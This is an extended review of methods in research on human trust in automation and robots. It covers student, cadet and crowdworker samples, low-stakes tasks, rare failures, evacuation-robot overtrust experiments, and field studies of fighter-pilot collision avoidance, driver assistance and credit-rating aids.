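Experiments have compared professionals with students since at least the 1990s. Lee and See cite a 1996 study by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. According to the usual account of Riley's work, nearly all the students switched the automation off when it became faulty, whereas almost half the pilots kept using it.

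The first result is a difference in level, but the second suggests that a failure changed the pilots' behavior less than the students'. If so, pooled student experiments would exaggerate how quickly pilots abandon a faulty system, and designers might worry about disuse when they should worry about misuse. However, switching a system off is a measure of reliance rather than trust. A pilot might keep faulty automation running out of professional habit, even after losing some trust in it.

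Expertise could plausibly have the opposite effect with AI that gives advice. An experienced radiologist may notice at once that a suggested diagnosis is wrong, while a lay participant might learn of the mistake only if the experimenter points it out. The same error rate could then greatly reduce the radiologist's trust and leave the lay participant's unchanged. This difference might disappear in an experiment with immediate feedback on every answer, so the results would depend on the feedback as well as the participants.

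### Cadets, students and older adults

In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2016) compared 59 civilian students, 53 cadets at the US Military Academy and 36 older adults with an average age of 70.5. They give the total as 146, but the groups add up to 148. Everyone read 16 short stories online about a character who uses an everyday device, such as a cash machine, a pacemaker or a car's blind-spot alert.

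The device worked in half the stories and failed in the other half. In half it only gave information, and in half it acted on its own. After each story, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the character should trust the device.

| Group | Device failed | Device worked | Effect of reliability | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 3.5 | 5.6 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Cadets | 4.8 | 4.5 | −0.3 | 4.7 |
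| Older adults | 4.9 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

The groups' average trust differed by less than half a point, but reliability had a large effect on the students' ratings and no significant effect on the others'. Anyone who checked only the averages would conclude that students are good substitutes for cadets. The effect of reliability across all participants was 0.8 points, far from the result in any of the three groups.

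Taken at face value, this is strong evidence against generalizing from students. Pak and colleagues suggest that cadets may treat automation as a teammate because military culture expects them to trust teammates and authority. The usual explanation for older adults is that declining working memory makes faults harder to notice, but Pak and colleagues point out that this can't explain the same pattern in young cadets.

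In each group, the ratings differ by about two points depending on one feature of the stories. Students' ratings averaged 5.6 when the device worked and 3.5 when it didn't. Cadets' ratings averaged 5.8 when the device gave information and 3.5 when it acted on its own. Older adults' ratings averaged about 6.0 for stories about consumer electronics and transportation and 3.9 for those about banking and health.

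The three groups may have responded to three different features with almost equal strength, but mislabeled stories in two groups' data would produce much the same pattern. The cadets' ratings of health devices fit this suspicion. They rated devices that provide information 6.2 and devices that act 2.7, roughly as one would expect for devices that work and devices that fail. The cadets and students were also both about 19 years old, and all three groups had nearly the same average score on a questionnaire about complacency toward automation.

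The article's descriptions of the stories are also inconsistent. Its table lists the pacemaker among the less reliable devices and the weather radio among the more reliable ones, but in its two sample stories the pacemaker works and the weather radio fails. None of this proves a mistake, and the group differences may be real. Someone with the original ratings could probably check quickly, and it would be worth doing before anyone cites the study as evidence that soldiers ignore reliability.

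Even if the data are correct, the comparison has limits. The reliable and unreliable stories were about different devices, so a group that disliked the devices in the reliable stories would seem insensitive to reliability. The cadets were students at a military academy, and experienced soldiers might respond differently again.

Students do not always respond to reliability either. Pak and colleagues mention two earlier experiments in which students did military tasks. In one, students trusted a combatant identification system more when they learned that it was more reliable. In the other, their trust did not vary with reliability. The task can evidently change the effect of reliability within one population, so a difference between two studies with different participants may not be due to the participants.

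### Why similar participants make human factors look weak

Restricted samples cause another problem for meta-analyses that compare human factors with features of the machine. Experimenters can vary a robot's accuracy as widely as they like, but a class of students contains only a narrow range of ages, incomes and careers, which limits how strongly these characteristics can correlate with trust.

If r is the correlation in the whole population, and u is the standard deviation of the characteristic in the sample divided by its standard deviation in the population, the expected correlation in the sample is

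r(sample) = u × r / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

This assumes that the relationship is linear and that people scatter equally around the line along its whole length. Suppose age correlates with trust at 0.30 among all adults, whose ages have a standard deviation of about 17 years. The students in the study by Pak and colleagues had a standard deviation of one year, so u is about 0.06 and the expected correlation among them is 0.02. If a characteristic had the same correlation with trust among all adults but varied half as much among students, the expected correlation among students would be 0.16.

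This could partly explain why, in the 2016 meta-analysis of trust in automation, human factors mattered about as much as the machine in comparisons of groups but much less in correlations. Researchers who compare groups can choose people who differ a lot, such as 19-year-olds and 70-year-olds, but those who correlate questionnaire answers within one class are limited to the differences among its students.

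Choosing extreme groups, by contrast, makes age look more important than it would be among ordinary users. So neither figure shows how much age matters in a particular workplace, where workers might range in age from 25 to 60. Research on the subject is also scarce. Pak and colleagues note that only eight of the 127 studies in the 2015 review of trust in automation examined aging.

Studies also disagree on whether older or younger adults trust machines more. Pak and colleagues found higher average trust among older adults than among students, in line with earlier work on automation, but one experiment in the 2011 robot meta-analysis found that younger adults trusted robots more. Older adults may well trust some machines more and others less. In the stories, their average trust rating was 6.3 for transportation devices and 3.8 for health devices.

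### What changes when researchers recruit online

Recruiting crowdworkers, who earn small sums for taking part in studies through online platforms, solves some of the problems with student samples. Researchers can quickly recruit hundreds of them, including people who are older than students and have jobs.

The variety among crowdworkers is limited, because they can all use a computer and have chosen to do online tasks. For this reason, Seaborn and colleagues treated participants in studies on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific as familiar with digital technology. Such a sample could be quite suitable for research on chatbots but rather unsuitable for research on robots in nursing homes.

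Crowdworkers are also unsupervised, and some may click through without reading. The table shows what would happen if 20% of participants answered at random on a scale from 1 to 7. The other 80% answer attentively, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1. When comparing two robots, they give average ratings of 4.5 and 5.0. For the correlation, everyone rates one robot's reliability and their trust in it. The attentive participants average 4 on both questions, while the inattentive ones pick one number at random and use it for both answers.

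| Measure | Everyone attentive | 20% inattentive |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in trust between two robots (d) | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| People needed per group for 80% power | 64 | about 170 |
| Correlation between rated reliability and trust (r) | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Inattention weakens the experimental effect because people who ignore the robot can't respond to its reliability. An online experiment would need more than two and a half times as many participants to make up for this. But inattention strengthens the correlation between ratings of reliability and trust, because people who give the same answer to every question appear to link the two. The correlation would be 0.50 even if attentive participants' ratings were unrelated. A meta-analysis of online studies could therefore underestimate effects in experiments and overestimate them in surveys.

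Questions worded in opposite directions help researchers spot careless participants. Someone who strongly agrees both that a robot is reliable and that it often fails is probably not reading the questions. Many researchers also include attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, and exclude participants who fail them.

Removing people who fail an attention check can make the groups less comparable if the check comes after they have seen the robot. Suppose the unreliable robot's video is more tedious, so more of its viewers stop concentrating and fail the check. The people who remain in that group are then more patient on average than those in the other group, even though the experimenter assigned everyone at random. A check before the video avoids this problem, but it can't detect people who lose interest later.

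Language models make attention checks less useful. A crowdworker can paste a single question into a chatbot or have an AI agent complete the whole study. The model processes the whole question and usually follows the instruction in it, so its answers can look like those of a careful participant. Written explanations used to be a reasonable way to spot careless participants, but a model can write fluent ones.

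Automated answers distort results differently from random ones, because a model that reads a story about a failing robot may give the low rating that the experimenter expects. If reliability had no effect on the human participants, but a fifth of the answers came from models that rated the reliable robot 1.5 points higher, the experiment would find an effect of 0.3 points. Recruiting more people from the same platform would make this false estimate more precise without correcting it.

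AI-generated responses are not a concern for most of the older evidence, because the robot and automation meta-analyses of 2011, 2016 and 2021 all pooled studies from before ChatGPT. Newer syntheses may include later studies, so their reviewers should record when each study collected its data, whether it did so online, and how it checked that participants were human.

Repeat participation is an older weakness of online platforms. A person who has done many studies may have learned that robots in experiments usually fail eventually, and so may trust them less from the start. The same worker could also appear in several studies in one meta-analysis. Reviewers would then count that worker as several people and treat the studies as independent, because they could not detect the overlap from the published articles.

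Moving a study online usually replaces the machine with a video or a written story, as well as changing the participants. It is therefore hard to attribute a difference between crowdworkers and laboratory participants to the people alone. Pak and colleagues asked about failures of pacemakers and automatic braking, but their participants had nothing to lose if the character in the scenario trusted the wrong device. Cadets, students and older adults who used the devices themselves might have responded more alike, because a real failure is harder to overlook than a sentence about one.

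### When a convenience sample is good enough

If researchers randomly assign students to a more or a less reliable robot, a difference in trust between the groups larger than chance would produce is due to the robot, however unusual the students are. A representative survey of nurses without random assignment could not show that reliability affects trust, because nurses who already trust a robot may use it more carefully and so have fewer failures.

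The sample also doesn't have to resemble the eventual users in every respect. In a simple case where one characteristic changes the effect,

effect among users − effect in the sample = b × (m(users) − m(sample))

where m is the group's average on that characteristic, and b is how much the effect changes for each unit of it. The error is zero if b is zero or if the two averages are equal. For instance, suppose each year of experience with automation reduces the effect of a breakdown by 0.05 standard deviations. An experiment on students with no experience would then overestimate the effect on pilots with ten years of experience by 0.50. If the same students differ from the pilots in musical taste, that presumably doesn't matter.

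Students are therefore a reasonable choice for testing whether an effect exists, especially if it depends on something that nearly everyone can see. Anyone watching a robot drop a box can see that it has failed, but noticing a subtle error in a medical recommendation takes knowledge that students lack. Students are also the right participants for studies of a product meant for students.

The direction of an effect probably carries over to new groups more often than its size. If the 2021 figures for robot performance are correct, an experiment with students would usually show correctly that better performance raises trust, but its estimate of how much could be wrong. The cadets' low ratings of reliable devices, if they are real, would be a case where even the direction did not carry over.

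When a sample contains several kinds of people, analysts can correct for their proportions. Suppose the effect of reliability is 0.80 among younger participants and 0.30 among older ones, and 90% of the sample is young. The average effect is 0.75. For a hospital where half the users are older, the analyst can weight the two groups equally and get 0.55. This requires separate results for each group, and it doesn't work if the sample has no older people. Meta-analysts often couldn't make even a rough correction, because an average age was available for fewer than half of the studies that Seaborn and colleagues examined.

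A direct comparison need not be very large. If students and nurses each rate both a reliable and an unreliable robot, and a person's two ratings correlate at 0.5, 64 people from each population give 80% power to detect a difference of 0.50 between their effects. This design needs 128 people in total, compared with roughly 500 if each participant sees only one robot.

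## Short tasks with little at stake

In many trust experiments, participants get a short introduction to an unfamiliar system, often a simulated one, make some decisions with its help, and rate how much they trusted it. They lose nothing if the system fails. A half-hour experiment of this kind would be little more useful to a hospital if it recruited nurses instead of students.

In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), for example, participants took turns with a robot to search an outdoor area for cubes that would help them decipher a code. They then solved a set of puzzles, waiting each time for the robot to recommend an answer before giving their own. Nobody told them how well they or the robot had done, and they filled in the trust questionnaire straight after the last puzzle.

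### How long people take part and what they can lose

Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, surveyed 83 papers reporting experiments in which people made decisions with help from an AI system. About 35% of the studies lasted an hour or less, with roughly 35 minutes of interaction. In 59%, participants had no experience with either the system or the task, and only six papers included a training session.

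Of the 65 quantitative studies, 20 gave decisions a real consequence. Twelve of these used money, but participants could lose money in only four and could only win a bonus in the other eight. A few others made people wait several seconds after a wrong decision or exert mental effort. Virtual consequences were much more common, with participants in 48 studies risking game points, a simulated car crash or injuries to imaginary people. Twelve studies had nothing at stake.

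*For Those About to Rely* (Schaschek, Spatscheck and Winkelmann, 2024) classified 55 experiments on reliance on AI. Participants completed more than one trial in 85% of the experiments and got no introduction to the AI in 51%. Experimenters paid for good performance in 44%, paid a fixed amount in 18% and offered no reward in 29%. The paper also labeled each task as low-stakes or high-stakes, and its lists of studies allow a comparison of the two.

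| Reward | Low-stakes tasks | High-stakes tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pay that depends on performance | 23 | 1 |
| Fixed pay | 7 | 3 |
| Non-monetary reward | 4 | 1 |
| No reward | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 44 | 11 |

The high-stakes tasks include clinical and legal decisions, but only one of the 11 experiments paid people according to how well they decided, so the stakes were mostly hypothetical. This may matter less for professionals, since a clinician may care about getting a case right without being paid for it, and eight of the 11 experiments took participants' knowledge of the field into account.

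Experiments also differ in whether and when participants get feedback. In 73% of the experiments that Schaschek and colleagues classified, participants never learned whether a decision was right, so they could respond to the AI's reliability only by noticing its errors themselves. Vereschak and colleagues found immediate feedback in 60% of the studies they reviewed, and feedback delayed by a day or more in only two. Immediate feedback is better for learning but often unrealistic. Someone who approves a loan, for example, may wait years to find out whether it was a mistake.

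### Trust or expected accuracy?

Lee and See's definition of trust includes vulnerability, and Hannibal (2023), in *The Trust Vulnerability Relation*, argues that vulnerability is a precondition of trust. *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust* argues that people need trust only when a risk exists or they perceive one. If nothing is at stake, Vereschak and colleagues would call the attitude "confidence" rather than trust. A participant who rates their trust in a robot 6 out of 7 after a riskless task may mean only that the robot is usually right.

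This could seem like a quarrel about words, but the difference affects what people do. Wagner, in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, illustrates trust with the game in which one person leans back and another catches them. Standing still is worth 6 points, being caught is worth 12 and being dropped is worth 0. If p is the chance of being caught, leaning back is worth it on average when

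12 × p + 0 × (1 − p) > 6, or p > 0.5

Now suppose the floor is concrete and being dropped is worth −48. Leaning back then makes sense only if p is above 0.9. Someone who is 80% sure the catcher will catch them should lean back in the first case but not in the second. Their estimate of the catcher is the same in both, so they would give the same answer to a question about expected accuracy.

The same arithmetic applies to a machine's reliability. If an aid had to be right at least 50% of the time to be worth following, a sensible person would follow one that is right 75% of the time as well as one that is right 95% of the time. If the threshold were 90%, they would follow only the more reliable aid. Reliability could therefore appear to have little effect on reliance in a low-stakes experiment, even though it would have a large effect where mistakes are serious.

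Experimenters can reasonably reply that people respond to small incentives and simulated danger. *Trust* (Law and Scheutz, 2019), a survey of 33 experiments with robots, describes a driving simulator study in which Pedersen and colleagues gave participants a small electric shock if the self-driving car crashed. People who expected a consequence took over the steering more often than the others and said they did so because they didn't trust the car, although it drove no worse for them.

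Vereschak and colleagues also cite economics research suggesting that people take more realistic risks in a virtual world if it is immersive enough. But participants still know that researchers aren't allowed to hurt them. Participants in one simulated evacuation rated its credibility at 1.5 out of 7.

### Experiments that varied the stakes

*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reports an experiment at George Mason University that used real money. Each of 30 participants received $50. Half stood to lose $10 if they scored too low in a seven-minute air-defense simulation, and the other half stood to lose $40. Each participant defended one zone with four drones, while an automated teammate defended another with four more. Participants could also destroy enemies in the teammate's zone, which Shaw treats as a sign of low trust.

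People who could lose $40 intervened more often and let fewer enemies through overall, but they did not score significantly higher. Shaw concludes that operators in risky situations may rely too little on automation and give themselves unnecessary work.

The scoring rules show when an intervention was a mistake. For the more valuable enemies, the participant gained 50 points if the teammate destroyed one in its own zone, gained 30 if they did it themselves, and lost 30 if it got through. If p is the chance that the teammate would succeed, leaving the enemy alone was better when

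50 × p − 30 × (1 − p) > 30, or p > 0.75

Assuming that interventions always succeeded and didn't distract participants from their own zone, the extra interventions were unnecessary only if the teammate would have destroyed more than three quarters of the enemies. The same threshold applies to the less valuable enemies. We can't tell from the scores whether the extra interventions were unnecessary, because an experiment with 15 people per group has 80% power only for differences of more than one standard deviation. People with $40 at stake may simply have tried harder everywhere, whatever they thought of their teammate.

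Chancey (2016) varied both risk and reliability in a dissertation at Old Dominion University, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*. The 88 participants each flew a simulated aircraft while responding to an alarm system that was 90% reliable at some times and 60% at others. Half were in a high-risk group and half in a low-risk group. The system's errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for others.

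In research on alarms, compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means carrying on when it is silent. More reliable alarms increased compliance only among people whose system tended to give false alarms, and reliance only among those whose system tended to miss problems. Participants also reported more trust in the more reliable system.

Chancey then tested whether trust explained the changes in behavior. The test multiplies the estimated effect of false alarms on trust by the estimated effect of trust on the response. The product was significant only in the high-risk groups. This fits the view that trust matters only when something is at stake, and suggests that a low-risk experiment can change both trust and behavior without one causing the other.

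This evidence is only suggestive. A result can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even when the two differ little, and this experiment had only about 22 people in each combination of risk and error type.

Pearson, Welk and colleagues (2016), in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, asked 126 students to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. A map of past bomb sites favored one route, and an intelligence officer in a 30-second video recommended another. Each student made a single decision in an online survey, for extra course credit, then rated how much they trusted each source and how risky the situation seemed.

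Students' choice of route did not differ significantly between the officer and the map. Students who saw more risk trusted the officer more, but their trust in the map was no different. This is a correlation between answers that students gave after choosing, so it doesn't show what would happen if the risk itself increased. Perhaps some students already trusted the officer, so his warnings made them see more danger.

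An earlier experiment by Lyons and Stokes, which did vary the risk, suggests the opposite. Pearson and colleagues report that its 40 participants relied more on the automation when risk was high, but they doubt this result because the sample was small and the human adviser's recommendations may have been inconsistent. The two studies also measured different things, since Lyons and Stokes recorded choices and the later result concerns ratings of trust.

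A reviewer could easily count the convoy study's 126 students twice in a meta-analysis, because they also appear in a second paper, Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn's *In Automation We Trust?* (2016). The first paper's table gives their average perceived risk as 47.8 on a scale that ended at 5, while the second paper gives 3.08.

These experiments make it fairly likely that stakes change how much people rely on machines, though not always in the same direction. People took over from the car and the automated teammate when they had more to lose, but Lyons and Stokes's participants, who led convoys, relied more on the automation. The results may differ because the drivers and drone operators could do the job themselves, whereas the convoy leaders had to choose between two advisers.

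There is much less evidence that stakes change the effect of reliability. An experiment must vary both to test this, and of these only Chancey's did. Danger may also change the effects of other factors. Law and Scheutz describe an experiment by You and Robert in which people trusted a robot of their own gender more, but only when the task was not very dangerous.

Meta-analyses have not shown how raising the stakes affects trust. The one by McKenna and colleagues found no clear difference between its categories of risk, but it compared kinds of risk in different studies, not larger and smaller amounts of the same risk. Even a clear difference would therefore not have shown the effect of higher stakes. McKenna and colleagues add that safety requirements may discourage experiments with physical risk, which need extra staff and a way to stop the robot.

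### Following a faulty robot through smoke

The most striking experiments with apparent danger are about evacuation. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room, taking an efficient route for half of them and a roundabout one for the other half. While each person was in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot then pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the person had come in through. All 26 people followed the robot's directions.

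The team had expected people who had seen the robot perform badly to ignore it. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency had not trusted a robot after it made mistakes. Unlike people in those on-screen simulations, participants in a smoky corridor did not seem to take the robot's past reliability into account.

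If danger has this effect, low-risk experiments could greatly exaggerate how much an earlier failure protects people from a bad machine. But the simulations and the building experiment differed in more than danger. One of the simulations had 114 participants with an average age of 32, who earned $2 each. The people in the building were mostly college students, earned $10 and saw a real robot in person.

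When everyone follows the robot, an experiment also can't show whether some people were more reluctant than others. Even if a fifth of the population would refuse to follow a robot that had just lost its way, there would be about a 5% chance that everyone in a group as small as 13 followed it.

Sixteen more volunteers took part in exploratory versions. In one, with six people, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture, and most of them still did not leave the way they had come. The result is alarming, but six people are too few to estimate how common such behavior is.

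It isn't clear that these people felt they were in danger. Wagner, one of the researchers, lists low realism scores, although participants did report more confusion. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the team considered that participants might have known they were safe, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. The last two reasons would probably be much weaker in a real fire.

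Wagner also describes an experiment by Booth and colleagues that avoids some of these problems, because the students in it didn't know they were being studied. A robot asked them to let it through a secure door shortly after they had received a security warning. When the robot had an excuse, 80% opened the door. Fifteen students later said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. They can't have done so because they wanted to complete an experiment, though they might have done so out of politeness.

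Later evacuation experiments were larger. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm during sessions with 112 unsuspecting people, and about 95% followed a robot to a less familiar exit. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023) describes a similar procedure in which the alarm went off after people had been reading for four minutes. The robot had guided them to the room without any planned error, so their willingness to follow it is less surprising.

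During an evacuation, other people may influence where someone goes more than a robot does. In a simulation described in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), participants could follow a robot or groups of people running to a different exit, and most followed the crowd. Experiments that test each participant alone with a robot may therefore overestimate how many people would follow one out of a busy building.

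### Failures too rare for an experiment

Many machines that people depend on fail far less often than those in experiments. Suppose that a system fails once in 10,000 uses. The chance that a participant sees no failure in a session of 100 trials is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰ = 0.99

| Failure rate | Average failures in 100 trials | Sessions with no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | almost none |
| 5% | 5 | 0.6% |
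| 1% | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

A participant would need about 30,000 trials, or 300 hours at 100 trials an hour, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at the lowest rate.

Comparing two very reliable systems is just as impractical. If one system fails once in 1,000 uses and another once in 10,000, about 9.5% of the first group and 1% of the second would see a failure in 100 uses. Even if seeing one lowered a person's trust by a standard deviation, the groups' average trust would differ by only about 0.085 standard deviations. The experimenter would need more than 2,000 people per group to detect that difference with 80% power.

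So experimenters make their machines fail often. Even the better of Chancey's alarm systems was wrong 10% of the time. Vereschak and colleagues report that researchers treat 60% to 70% accuracy as the minimum for studying trust, because a worse system mostly produces distrust. They expect the minimum to vary with context and consider even 80% too low for medicine.

Pooled effects of reliability therefore mostly describe machines that fail between once in three uses and once in a hundred. Extending them to better machines requires a guess about how trust changes with reliability. Ross found that trust rose by about one standard deviation when accuracy went from 75% to 95%. If each percentage point of accuracy adds the same amount of trust, going from 99.9% to 99.99% would raise trust by only 0.0045 standard deviations. But if trust depends on the proportional drop in failures, the fivefold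 drop in Ross's experiment implies that this tenfold drop would raise trust by 1.4 standard deviations. Both rules fit Ross's two accuracy levels, but their predictions differ by a factor of about 300.

Both predictions may be of little use, because a person can't easily tell 99.9% reliability from 99.99%. Someone who uses the better system 20 times a day would see a failure about once every 500 days. Until then, their trust would depend on other things, such as the maker's reputation or what colleagues say.

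With such systems, complacency is a bigger concern than low trust. Complacent operators check a machine too little to notice when it goes wrong, and Shaw notes that very high trust in an imperfect system can lead to this. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on the failure rate f, the loss L from an unnoticed failure and the cost c of a check. Checking pays on average if

f × L > c

If a system fails 30% of the time, checking it is worthwhile when missing a failure is more than about three times as bad as the effort of a check, but if it fails once in 10,000 times, missing a failure has to be more than 10,000 times as bad. That may be true in aviation or surgery, but it almost never is in a laboratory. A participant who is there for course credit and stops checking a nearly perfect system may therefore be behaving sensibly, and the experimenter can't tell whether the same person would be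 complacent in a cockpit.

A laboratory task can match a real system's average loss per use and still expose people to failure far more often. A task with a 30% failure rate and a 10-cent penalty costs an average of 3 cents per use, the same as a real system that fails once in 10,000 uses and costs $300 each time. In a session of 100 uses, the laboratory participant is reminded about 30 times that the machine is fallible, while the real user will probably go through their first 100 uses without seeing a failure.

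An experimenter can get closer to real use by letting the machine work perfectly for most of a session and then making it fail once. This tests whether people notice a first failure, but it gives only one observation per person, after less than an hour of good performance rather than months. The timing of the failure also affects participants' answers. Vereschak and colleagues cite evidence that the effect of an early mistake on trust is unlikely to fade, and that a mistake near the end can distort how people remember the whole session.

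### What short tasks do well

An experimenter who controls every error can separate causes that normally occur together. Real alarm systems differ in how often they are wrong, how they are wrong and what they protect against. Chancey held overall reliability constant and changed only whether the errors were false alarms or misses, which revealed the different effects on compliance and reliance.

In another example Shaw describes, 161 students supervised four simulated drones that identified vehicles as friendly or enemy. For some students, one drone was 70% accurate and the other three were perfect. Students who received no information about accuracy trusted all four about equally. Those who knew each drone's accuracy and got feedback after each decision rated the faulty one lower. In a real unit, the drones would also differ in age, crew and mission, and nobody would know their exact error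 rates. It would therefore be hard to tell whether one bad drone had changed people's trust in the rest.

Short tasks also let researchers study failures that would be unethical to cause in real use, such as giving pilots false alarms on a passenger flight to see when they stop responding, or sending people toward a blocked room during a fire. With a flight simulator or artificial smoke, researchers can watch people make the same mistakes without endangering anyone.

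## Field studies and studies over time

An experimenter can give a pilot a false alarm in a simulator, but cannot reproduce the experience of using the same alarm system for three years. Field studies follow people who use a real system in their work or daily life, and longitudinal studies measure the same people repeatedly. Researchers have done few of either on trust in machines, and most of the results are in a form that meta-analysts cannot pool.

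### One rating after one interaction

In 2011, Hancock and colleagues found that researchers measured trust in robots almost exclusively by asking people once, after a specific interaction. Every effect in their appendices comes from a questionnaire or survey. They also found that researchers had mostly studied trust at a single moment, not how it develops.

Single ratings of trust are still common. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) had 711 people rate their trust in police facial recognition after watching a video of about two minutes, and 227 people rate their trust in a system for paying by face after watching one of under four minutes. Nobody used either system in the study. Beltrão and colleagues treat such ratings as a baseline because they expect trust to change as people learn about a system, but detecting that change would require measuring trust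 again.

A study of a real machine can still be short. *Users’ Trust Evolvement in Fully Driverless Robotaxis During First Ride* (2026) examines passengers' trust in driverless taxis on real roads, where a failure could hurt them. This is much closer to real use than watching a video, but the study covers only the first ride, and regular passengers may feel quite differently by their fiftieth.

Some longer studies include trust only as a secondary variable. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. Their main outcomes were loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. They examined trust in the chatbot as a possible predictor of these outcomes, so a reviewer who requires trust as an outcome would exclude the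 experiment.

### Why the World Trade Center robots are not in the average

Hancock and colleagues excluded Casper and Murphy's 2003 article on the World Trade Center rescue robots because it lacked the data needed to calculate an effect size. (They say they excluded six articles for this reason, but list seven.) They classed three other articles, on rescue robots and robots for police SWAT teams, as non-empirical.

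A disaster site offers no comparison group, because nobody can repeat the rescue with a less reliable robot. Researchers could in principle ask the same rescuers to rate their trust on the first day and the tenth, and calculate

d = (mean on day 10 − mean on day 1) / standard deviation

But this measures how trust changed over ten days, during which the rescuers gained experience, grew tired and perhaps saw a robot break down. A reviewer averaging the effects of reliability can't include it.

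Excluding the article was reasonable, since an average can't include a study without a number. But it makes the pool unrepresentative, because settings where a comparison group is harder to set up are less likely to be in the average, and comparison groups are hardest to set up where people depend on a machine for their safety.

### Fighter pilots and a system that seldom acts

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), one of the better-studied military deployments, takes over a fighter jet's controls when the jet is about to hit the ground. According to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a slide presentation from ASASI, an Australian society of air safety investigators, the system had been in development since at least 1983. Pilots fiercely resisted it even though it could save their lives. The slides, which the US Air Force cleared for release in 2017, list four confirmed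 saves.

*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year of an interview study of F-16 pilots. Lyons, Ho and colleagues studied the test pilots who flew with Auto-GCAS before it reached the fleet. Their trust depended on whether the system avoided unnecessary activations, whether it maneuvered as a pilot would, and whether their training had demonstrated its reliability. This agrees with the laboratory evidence that performance and false alarms affect trust.

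Most pilots in the deployment also had to learn of the system's successes from training, colleagues and the news, sources that laboratory tasks usually leave out. With four saves across a whole fleet, hardly any pilot could have learned from personal experience that the system works. Most would have seen it do nothing, or activate when they didn't need it.

ASASI's presentation lists visibility among the things that built trust, along with interviews and surveys of pilots, transparency and repeated redesign. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions press coverage of the first F-16 the system saved, in Syria, and says the researchers hoped to see more such articles. Participants in a typical experiment have no colleagues who have used the machine, so reputation can't affect the result.

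It is hard to tell how much the saves, the publicity, the redesigns and the pilots' growing experience each contributed, because they all came in the same few years and no comparison squadron got the system without the publicity. Interviews can reveal influences that a questionnaire's author would not have thought of, but they can't separate the effects of influences that occurred at the same time.

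The same presentation discusses a Black Hawk helicopter crash that killed seven Marines and four Louisiana Guardsmen, and the question of why crews are reluctant to use automation. Crashes can show how serious the consequences of this reluctance may be, but they are poor evidence of how common it is, because flights on which a crew ignores the automation and lands safely aren't investigated.

Wang (2025) reviews more than 200 hours of test flights, from 2021 to 2023, of an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. Wang criticizes models that treat trust as fixed once the factors affecting it are known, and applies several theories to how trust rose and fell during normal autonomous flight. These records cover far more time than a laboratory session. But test crews expect faults and have a duty to look for them, so their trust may develop differently from that of ordinary crews.

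### Drivers after two weeks

Pilot Assist is a driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane and at a set speed. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, researchers followed groups of 10, 10 and 9 drivers for four weeks. They recorded when drivers did something distracting with their eyes and hands or took both hands off the wheel, and compared the first two weeks with the last two. In the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to do these things with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually, though the pattern differed between groups.

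The study repeated an analysis by Reagan and colleagues, who had found that drivers were more distracted when using the system in the second half of a four-week trial than in the first. A half-hour simulator session would probably have missed this increase. The increase fits the idea of complacency from laboratory research, but it developed as a habit over weeks, in drivers who risked a real crash.

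The comparison with manual driving is a strength, because if drivers had become less careful just from getting used to the study, their manual driving should have become more distracted too. The comparison doesn't rule out self-selection, since drivers may learn which roads suit the system and turn it on mostly there, where looking away seems safer. The groups had about ten drivers each, so it is also unclear whether they really differed.

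The researchers also did not need a trust questionnaire to study drivers looking away from the road. A driver may look away because they trust the car, because they are bored, or because looking away has never had consequences. The results are useful to a road-safety agency whichever is true, but a meta-analyst cannot get an effect on trust from them.

### Nearly five thousand credit decisions

*The Role of Complexity Within Intelligent Decision Aids on User Reliance* (Williams, 2020) analyzed a large financial firm's records from June to August 2019. A decision aid estimated how likely a business customer was to default within twelve months and converted the estimate to a rating on a 27-point scale, which an employee could accept or override. The 250 randomly chosen users in the sample overrode 512 of 4,940 ratings (10.4%).

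Williams found that each step up a five-level scale of job titles multiplied the odds of accepting the rating by about 1.45. The direction was the same in Williams's alternative models, though the result was not always significant. The theory behind the study predicts the opposite, that experienced people rely less on a decision aid unless they know it well, it suits how they think and the task is complex. Williams's finding resembles an older one that pilots relied on automation more than students did.

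Seniority was not randomly assigned, however. Senior employees may handle different customers, and the sample mixed staff who managed risk with staff who looked after client relationships. Williams could not obtain the users' ages or details such as the size of a transaction. The sample for comparing job titles is also effectively 250 people rather than 4,940 decisions.

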